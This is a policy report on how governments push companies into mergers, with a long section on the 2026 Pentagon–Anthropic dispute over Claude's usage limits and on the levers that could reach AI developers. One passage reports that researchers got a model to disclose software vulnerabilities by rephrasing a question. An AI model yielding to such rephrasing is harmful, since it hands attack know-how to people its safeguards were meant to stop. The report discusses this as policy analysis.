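| Procurement | US defence companies, 1990s | No stated penalty | Sell or leave the industry | None | Many mergers, none clearly compelled | Mostly |
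| Pressure on directors | Bank of America, 2008 | Directors' seats | A weak contract claim | Doubtful | Completed the Merrill purchase | Yes |
| Investment screening | Nippon Steel and US Steel, 2025 | Losing the purchase and a $565 million fee | Its other business | Full power to block | Purchase with a golden share | So far |
| Investment screening | UniCredit and Banco BPM, 2025 | Costly conditions on the purchase | Drop the bid | Partly unlawful | No merger | – |
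| State shareholding | Hanjin KAL and Asiana, 2020 | Losing new capital | Do without Asiana | By contract | Takeover | So far |
| Antitrust waiver | HBOS and Lloyds TSB, 2008 | Losing the buyer and promised capital | Perhaps state support alone | Could permit, not compel | Merged | Yes, without the TSB branches |

### Why the levers rank in this order

Statutes and emergency ordinances rank as the most coercive because they take the decision away from people who might refuse. The Swiss ordinance did this only for shareholders, but Credit Suisse's board had no other option. Britain's 1930 coal Act is an exception. It put less pressure on mine owners than the banks' lending freeze put on LG, because the owners could avoid merging by waiting.

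Last-resort loans, credit withdrawal and production quotas come next. A company can refuse to merge, but it may not survive if it does. The three levers are about equally effective but differ greatly in coerciveness, meaning how much worse off a company is after refusing than if the government had never asked. If the government had left them alone, LG and the Chinese smelters would have kept their credit and quotas, while Chrysler would have gone into liquidation. Coerciveness therefore measures how much the owners have to complain about. The ranking uses the difficulty of refusing instead, because it is a better guide to whether a merger will happen.

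The effect of pressure on directors and of procurement depends on how much the company needs the state and whether officials are willing to use that dependence. The Pentagon was as dominant a customer in 1993 as the Post Office had been in 1930, but it never made a contract conditional on a merger.

Screening, minority shareholdings and waivers rank last because they mostly change which willing companies can merge. By October 2008 HBOS had little choice but to merge, because the government had made new capital depend on the merger, not because it had waived competition rules. A majority stake would rank much higher, since its holder can usually replace the board.

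### Weak companies and healthy ones

A company's financial condition usually mattered more than the government's formal powers. Japan's car industry in the 1960s is a good test because the government used the same tools on financially strong and weak companies. *A History of Japan's Government-Business Relationship* (Genther, 1990) describes how the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) tried to merge carmakers before the country opened its market to foreign competition. Japan had eleven carmakers by 1965. MITI wrote a bill that would have given it power to reorganise several industries, but banks, the competition authority and the main business federation opposed it, and parliament never passed it.

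MITI then had to rely on advice and state loans. Only one complete merger of carmakers followed, when Nissan absorbed Prince in 1966. Prince was in financial trouble, and its bank had started looking for a partner before MITI became involved. Healthier companies resisted merging. A plan to combine Mitsubishi, Isuzu and Fuji Heavy Industries collapsed, partly because the other two feared that Mitsubishi would take them over.

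But a desperate company can still refuse. In September 2008 the investment bank Morgan Stanley was running out of cash, and Paulson, Bernanke and Timothy Geithner, the head of the New York Fed, were pressing its chief executive, John Mack, to sell it to JPMorgan Chase for a token price. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Mack recalled answering, "I won't do it. I'll take the firm down." He then raised $9 billion from the Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ.

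Mack's account flatters him, but Paulson has also talked about the refusal. He said he had feared what another big collapse after Lehman Brothers would do to the country, according to *John Mack and Hank Paulson cast their movie* (Sellers, 2010). That fear gave Mack bargaining power, because the officials could not comfortably let his bank fail. They also helped him find an alternative to selling it. Fortune's *Mack and Morgan Stanley* (2008) reported that the US Treasury gave the Japanese bank confidence to invest.

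Three months later Paulson and Bernanke had more success with Bank of America, which was not about to run out of cash. Bank of America had signed a merger agreement, and the Fed already supervised it. Morgan Stanley had signed nothing, and the Fed began supervising it as a bank holding company only after Mack had refused. Distress therefore makes a company easier to push into a merger only if nobody else will rescue it. A government can sometimes push a stronger company if it has power over the company's directors.

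### Combining levers

Most governments used more than one lever, because removing an obstacle to a merger does not give a company a reason to merge. Britain added capital to its waiver for HBOS, and Switzerland added loans and guarantees to its ordinance. The US government now combines powers in deals unrelated to mergers. In July 2025 it used several at once to give the rare-earth company MP Materials loans and a modified price floor, according to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals* (2026).

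However, combining several weak levers does not produce a strong one. MITI offered carmakers advice, tax relief and loans, but got only one full merger. Its merger loans totalled 11.9 billion yen, Genther found, while Mitsubishi alone invested 75 billion yen in its vehicle division from 1966 to 1969. The railways, by contrast, merged under a single statute.

### Partners, deadlines and penalties

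Mergers happened faster when the government named the partner and set a deadline. Lakshmi Vilas Bank merged ten days after the draft scheme appeared. The merger plan for America's railroads took almost ten years to produce and was not binding.

South Korea's 1998 agreement with its largest business groups suggests that a deadline also needs a penalty. Under the FSC's text, a chip company that blocked the merger risked losing credit. But the text set no specific penalty if Samsung and Daewoo missed their 15 December deadline for settling the swap of Samsung's car business for Daewoo's electronics business.

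Neither pair met its deadline. RCR Wireless' *Merger Talks Slow Between Korean Semiconductor Companies* reported that the chip talks had reached an impasse, but LG gave in within two weeks. Samsung and Daewoo negotiated for six months without result, and Samsung then applied to put its car company into receivership, according to The Auto Channel.

The penalty probably explains much of the difference, since the big groups resisted the government throughout. *'Big Deal' or big disappointment?* (Cherry, 2005) describes their opposition to the reforms as "staunch". But Daewoo was also a much worse partner than Hyundai. Euromoney reported that Daewoo's debt had grown from 42.8 trillion won to 57 trillion in a year, and that by July 1999 it was close to collapse. A threat to Samsung's credit might not have made the Daewoo deal work.

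### Companies with somewhere else to go

TSMC had enough customers to ignore Washington's interest in a deal with Intel. Honda was in a similar position in the 1960s. One of MITI's plans would have kept Honda from entering the car market, but it was already Japan's largest motorcycle maker and a major exporter. Its founder told officials that if they wanted to give Honda orders, they should buy its shares.

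When MITI proposed in the late 1960s to group the Japanese car industry around Toyota and Nissan, smaller carmakers found protection in partnerships with American companies. Mitsubishi announced one with Chrysler in May 1969, and Isuzu followed with General Motors and Mazda with Ford. MITI had promoted mergers partly to keep American companies from gaining a foothold in Japan, but its pressure helped them gain one.

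But other business protects a company only to the extent that it covers the loss from refusing. Western Air Express had a profitable mail contract and still gave in, because that contract could not make up for losing the central route. A company without other business may still refuse if it doubts that the government or its creditors will act. Hynix's board refused a sale to Micron in 2002, although its creditors could have replaced the directors.

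### Deals that courts and new governments reopen

Steven Davidoff Solomon and David Zaring's 2009 article *Regulation by Deal* argued that US officials met the financial crisis with improvised deals at the limits of their legal authority. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule thought the law had constrained officials much less. Davidoff (2008), in *Puzzled by the government's response to the financial crisis?*, reported their view that the government had exploited "black and gray holes" in the law.

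The evidence supports both views. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, three months before the dispute over Merrill. Bernanke later testified that the government had lacked the legal authority to make Bank of America buy Lehman, which suggests that the law did restrain officials. Switzerland's government gave its regulator a new power on the evening it was needed, which is closer to what Posner and Vermeule describe. But a court later found that power unconstitutional, and that ruling is under appeal.

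Davidoff Solomon and Zaring (2018) expect this delay, arguing in *Transactional Administration* that courts hold back during a crisis and become more willing to intervene as it fades. In 2008, for example, courts in Delaware and New York declined to stop the sale of Bear Stearns. They also discuss the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the US government took over that year. Shareholders did not sue over the original rescue, which had a firm basis in statute, but sued when the government later renegotiated its terms.

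A new government can also reverse its predecessor's decisions. Roosevelt cancelled the airmail contracts less than a year after taking office, and Trump allowed the US Steel purchase five months after Biden prohibited it.

However, courts and new governments usually leave the merger in place. Credit Suisse's bondholders may recover money, and Lloyds had to give up branches, but neither bank has had to undo its merger. TWA outlasted the contract that led to its creation. Investors who object to a compelled merger may therefore recover money by suing later, but a company that wants to stay independent generally has to resist before the deal closes.

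Davidoff Solomon and Zaring would accept government by deal in a financial crisis but want limits on it at other times. They suggest waiting periods before deals take effect and equal treatment of companies in similar positions. Both would weaken levers that depend on haste or on singling out one company.

### Missing refusals and other limits

This report includes only cases that someone recorded, so they are not a random sample. Governments and companies have little reason to publicise a merger that officials suggested and directors turned down. At the end of 2019, advisers to Japan's prime minister suggested that Nissan and Honda merge. PYMNTS's *Japan Looked for Nissan-Honda Merger to Create a National Giant* reported that both companies rejected the idea immediately. The public knows about the proposal because three people spoke to the Financial Times, according to The Drive's *Japanese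 Officials Tried to Push for a Nissan-Honda Merger*.

Successful pressure can stay hidden too. *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation* (Zaring 2023) describes American bank regulation as secret and not reviewed by the courts. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring note that companies may also be afraid to sue a government that can retaliate. Participants who write their own histories choose what to include. Swagel (2009), an assistant secretary at the US Treasury during the crisis, calls his account incomplete and selective.

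Informal pressure looks more effective than it is because some refusals go unrecorded, and rarer than it is because some successes do too. Statutes leave a public record even when they fail, as the coal Act did. The ranking is therefore most reliable for statutes and least reliable for pressure on directors, where one leaked memo could change it.

Most levers also have only one or two cases, so it is hard to separate a lever's effect from the circumstances. *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) covers Japanese policy towards aircraft, petrochemicals and mainframe computers. The government favoured limiting the number of companies in all three industries, but the results differed significantly.

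Finally, some of the mergers might have happened without the government. Prince's bank might well have found a buyer on its own, and several defence companies were already selling divisions before the Pentagon dinner.

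## What the US government has done to AI developers: the Anthropic dispute

The fullest test so far of state pressure on a frontier AI developer is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The government wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude; it was not seeking a merger. When the company refused in February 2026, the government told federal agencies and defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic went to two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

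### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This largely undisputed history appears in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

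Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it by itself. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

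In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits on Claude's use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

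Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it can bar agencies and their contractors from using that supplier. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

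Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Agencies reacted quickly. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the State Department told staff in an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Anthropic received the formal designations, dated 3 March, on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

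### The case for each side

Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo two days earlier. He argued that an AI model is a black box that its maker can alter, and that if Anthropic disapproved of an operation, it might disable Claude or change the model's behavior while troops were relying on it. He also thought that a supplier's terms should not restrict the military more than the law does.

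Two episodes made this worry more concrete. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic told the Pentagon that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to media reports about the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

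Part of this argument works without proof that Anthropic would interfere. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, stresses the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who is unsure whether a tool will work has to plan as if it might not, whatever the supplier intends.

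Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also believed that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law gave too little protection. And it said that dropping the limits would contradict its founders' purpose in starting the company.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the Pentagon had accepted, it would no longer have depended on Claude directly. But defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the military, and the government told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers did not adequately address that risk. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that the ordinary rules seemed to cover subcontractors.

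### Two statutes with different definitions

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Both require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence act that Congress passed after a 2010 report on attacks on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
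| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin struck the designation down on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

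Neither law supports everything that Hegseth announced on 27 February. The government conceded to Lin that no statute let Hegseth bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon can refuse to buy from Anthropic and stop contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon, but it can't control what they use for other customers.

### Why Lin struck down one designation

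Lin held that the word "adversary" and the verbs around it describe covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and refused to remove them. In her view, being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier a potential enemy of the United States.

She also found no technical basis for the fear that Anthropic would interfere during an operation. Once the military has a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it first. By the summer the government had stopped relying on this fear and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

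The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law required. It never explained which less intrusive measures it had considered. Its own rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating with the company.

Lin also ruled on constitutional grounds. Michael's memo had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown, and Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. She thought the government's other conduct confirmed this, because it had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and had kept negotiating with the company afterwards. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance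 to respond before the government acted.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

### Why the appeals court upheld the other

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) starts from the broader words of the 2018 law. "Department of War" is the administration's new name for the Pentagon.

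According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude to deny the government some of Claude's functions when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this treats an openly stated licence term as a security threat.

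The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny), and it did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. It also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In one 2025 case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

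The two courts' findings can both be true because they concern a model at different times. Lin asked mainly whether Anthropic could access a version the military already had, and found that it could not. The appeals court thought it mattered more that Anthropic shapes each new version before delivering it, because the military cannot keep using old models forever.

The courts could also both be right about the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But they disagreed about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. It also held that the need to act quickly justified notifying Anthropic afterwards. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, and Hegseth had considered and rejected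 the company's response by 3 June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words listed with it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, Whitford (2026) reported. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress said the law was for.

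Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and becoming a national security threat. This part of the case matters most for government leverage, because most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could apply to most of them. Refusing to merge would not itself be a supply-chain risk, because it does not change how a product works. But an official who wanted a merger could threaten to designate a developer a supply-chain risk because of its model's restrictions, although a court might recognize that reason as a pretext.

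### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

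Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). There is no public sign of a settlement.

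### How much the pressure hurt

A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys elsewhere, so losing the Pentagon's own business was an ordinary risk for Anthropic. The coercion was the threat to its business with everyone else.

That part was much larger. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

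Anthropic made these forecasts to persuade a judge, and the worst of them did not come true. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen during the dispute, and the company listed its shares in November 2026. But Lin had suspended the measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began, so Anthropic's success is weak evidence of how it would have done under the full ban.

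In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges deciding how the military should obtain AI during an armed conflict.

In practice, the government kept using Claude. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an April opinion piece, said the administration was reportedly letting its employees and contractors use it while Lin's order was in force. The Air Force reportedly told contractors to purge Anthropic's products, then suspended the instruction.

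Parts of the government also wanted more from Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it planned to deploy for defensive cybersecurity. On 17 April, Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials. According to press reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos. Use by an intelligence agency makes it harder for the government to frighten the company by calling it a security risk.

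The Pentagon was still in a better position than Roosevelt was when he cancelled the airmail contracts in 1934, because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". OpenAI's willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic, but it did not give the NSA a replacement for Mythos.

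The pressure may grow if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands. Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk despite Lin's decision, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. After the appeals ruling, lawyers writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the 2018 law requires. But a contractor may find it simpler to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon project, so a narrow designation can have some of the effect of Hegseth's unlawful boycott.

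### Control over who may use new models

The government has also tried to influence whom Anthropic serves. In June 2026 it reportedly ordered restrictions on foreign nationals' access to the company's newest models. The White House has reportedly had a say in who gets early access to new models, and in October Michael reportedly threatened export controls.

Such measures have a plausible security reason. A model that helps defenders find weaknesses in software can also help attackers find them, so a government may reasonably want to know who gets it first. Anthropic itself briefed senior officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company.

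But these measures could put more pressure on an AI developer than the Pentagon's designations did. A company that loses military contracts can sell to private customers instead. Limits on foreign users and exports leave it with fewer private customers, and a delay in releasing a new model gives competitors time to catch up.

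## Which levers would reach frontier AI developers

The US government's greatest power over frontier AI developers comes from their need for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. It can also restrict who may use a new model. Its purchases give it much less power, except over SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in 2026. Estimates of how far each lever would push a developer towards a merger are inferences from what the company depends on and what officials have already done.

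### Government contracts

The US government provided 20.9% of SpaceX's $18.67 billion in revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). No other customer accounted for more than 10%. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) notes that the total includes xAI and the social network X. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the AI unit containing them took in only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the government's money therefore probably pays for launches and satellites.

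A government that wanted xAI to merge could therefore threaten SpaceX's rocket contracts. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors a worse relationship with the Trump administration could hurt this business. But the Pentagon had only two American suppliers of launch vehicles in 2020, so it would have trouble carrying out the threat.

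Anthropic is far less exposed. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so the agreement was worth at most about 0.15% of its revenue. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. The larger danger is that these customers leave because the government wants them to, as the dispute over Anthropic's supply-chain risk designations showed.

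OpenAI and Google each received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both earn most of their money from advertising, so neither would merge its AI business to keep a contract of that size.

### Suppliers of compute

Anthropic rents most of its compute from companies that also build or sell competing models. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Your AI Reference (2026) gives the terms of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, citing CNBC's reading of the SpaceX prospectus.

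| Anthropic's supplier | Known terms |
|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity |
| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts of Google's own AI chips |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029; either side can end it on 90 days' notice |

Officials would find it hard to use the SpaceX contract to put pressure on Anthropic. SpaceX could lawfully end the contract within three months, but it brings SpaceX $15 billion a year, almost four times what the company earned from the US government in 2025. Officials would have to threaten SpaceX with a very large loss, or find it another tenant for the data centre.

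Amazon also helps finance Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an Amazon credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers promised compute, and an option for Amazon to invest up to $5 billion more. If the government turned Amazon against Anthropic, Anthropic could lose chips and money at the same time. But Amazon would lose some of the value of its investment and a customer committed to spending $100 billion.

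OpenAI also rents compute from Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies. Google is harder to reach this way because it designs its own chips and owns data centres. Meta and SpaceX own data centres too, but they buy many of their chips from Nvidia, which needs export licences from the US government. Officials could ask Nvidia to serve a favoured developer first.

The federal government could apply gentler pressure through electricity and building permits. State and local authorities issue most of these permits, but the federal government controls its own land and can speed up or slow down federal environmental reviews. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Being shut out of such sites would delay a developer but not put it out of business, because it could still build on private land.

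### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. Farber (2026), a law professor, writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the Act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control". Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for subsidising industries they favour.

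Two powers under the US Defense Production Act could affect compute. The government can use a priority order to make a company accept a defence contract and fill it before other work, and an allocation order to decide how companies distribute materials, services or facilities. Neither power lets the president order companies to merge.

A contractor with a priority order must also place priority orders with its own suppliers for what it needs to fill that order. The Act protects a supplier from damages if it breaks other contracts to comply.

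Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 suitable chips. Developer A rents 60,000 of them, developer B rents 20,000, and 20,000 are idle. B wins a priority defence contract that needs 50,000 more. The cloud company can supply the 20,000 idle chips and take the other 30,000 from A. A then loses half its compute, even though the government never gave A an order.

In principle, the government could use the Act to move compute from one developer to another. Officials would have to connect B's work to national defence, which the Act defines broadly. To control the general distribution of chips in the civilian market, the president would also have to find that they were scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A court might doubt these findings if the real purpose was to weaken A until it agreed to a merger.

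The transfer could happen quickly. Drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer, jhallard estimates in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that redirecting new chip orders would take months or years, but repurposing existing data centres could take weeks. This assumes the receiving company can run the equipment. A developer whose software runs on Nvidia chips could not immediately use a data centre full of Amazon chips.

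It is less clear whether the government could use the Act to make a developer change its model, as Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to do to Anthropic in February 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concludes that the answer depends on what the government demands and that the Act's ambiguities "cut both ways". Companies can generally reject a priority order for something they do not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that Claude without its limits was a different product. Cloud companies would find this objection much harder to make because they already sell computing time.

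The Act's main powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them. They appear to have been in force in late 2026, since Newsroom America's list of actions connected with the Act includes a Pentagon investment in a maker of satellite amplifiers that September and a survey of about 500 manufacturers that November.

### Export rules on models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It presumably could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

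For those two models, this did more immediate damage than the Pentagon's designations, which left private customers free to use Claude. It also showed how a supplier can involve the government. According to media reports summarised by Fortune (2026), Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, then took the finding to the White House. Amazon may have been alarmed by the finding, but it also sells models that compete with Anthropic's.

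A new model earns the most while it is ahead of its rivals, so a developer might concede a lot to avoid a delay of several months. But the government's authority to restrict a model's export is uncertain. Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued after losing access to Fable and argued that no existing export category covers models that customers use over the internet (Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*). Even with that authority, officials would have to explain why a model that was too dangerous to export became safe once its developer agreed to merge.

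These rules would have less effect on a model whose files a company had already published, as Meta did with its Llama models, because nobody can switch off the copies.

Chip export controls put less pressure on American developers because they do not need an export licence for chips they use at home. In November, Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* on a rule that further limited Chinese companies' access to compute.

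### Public stakes and seizure

On 5 June 2026 President Trump confirmed that officials were considering government stakes in AI developers, and said he would probably meet "all the big" ones the following week. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman for over a year. Under this idea, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay a dividend to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that week that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

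Trump presented the plan as a way to share profits with the public. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI's part in it also suggests that the plan was an offer rather than a threat, although a company that expects the government to demand shares may prefer to propose its own terms.

How far the talks went after June is unclear. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October describes special shares for its founders, employees, trustees and business partners, but none for the government.

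An ordinary minority stake would give the government little say over a merger. In October 2026 SpaceX had about 8.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.3 billion Class B shares, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Each Class B share carries ten votes. If the government bought Class A shares equal to a tenth of all shares, it would have about 2% of the votes. To get more influence, it would need a golden share or a contract, which is how Washington got influence at US Steel.

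The government could also take a whole company. The Fifth Amendment allows it to seize private property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) notes that Anthropic was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation when it listed its shares, but suggests the government might pay much less. If compensation follows the market price, officials who frighten away customers and investors also reduce what the government must pay. Shareholders could respond that courts usually ignore changes in value caused by the project for which the government takes the property.

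If the US government owned two developers, it could merge them, as Britain merged its steel companies after 1967. But a president would need authority from Congress to seize them. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because he lacked that authority.

### Money after the autumn fall in AI shares

No frontier developer is known to need a rescue loan. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and had generated cash in the first half of the year. The company listed its shares in November even though AI shares were falling.

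Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, about six times what it has on hand. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, more than its current annual revenue. The company therefore has to keep growing or raising money.

SpaceX had less financial leeway before it listed its shares. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts its debt at $29.1 billion. Its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it spent $7.72 billion on AI equipment and buildings. If its cash had kept falling at that rate, it would have run out in less than two more quarters, but the listing gave SpaceX a new source of money. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March, and Alphabet and Meta can borrow against their advertising profits.

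A government could help cause the cash shortage it later offers to relieve. jhallard imagines a public fight between the government and a developer, which drives away the developer's senior staff and investors. The company then cannot pay for compute it has already ordered, and the government guarantees its loans in return for board seats. The government could also ask for a merger at that point, as the US Treasury did with Chrysler. By Zimmerman's test, this would be far more coercive than the Chrysler rescue, because the government itself would have removed the company's better options.

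However, the threat to let a large developer fail would be hard to believe. The developer's cloud suppliers have built data centres relying on its promises, so its collapse would also hurt them and their lenders.

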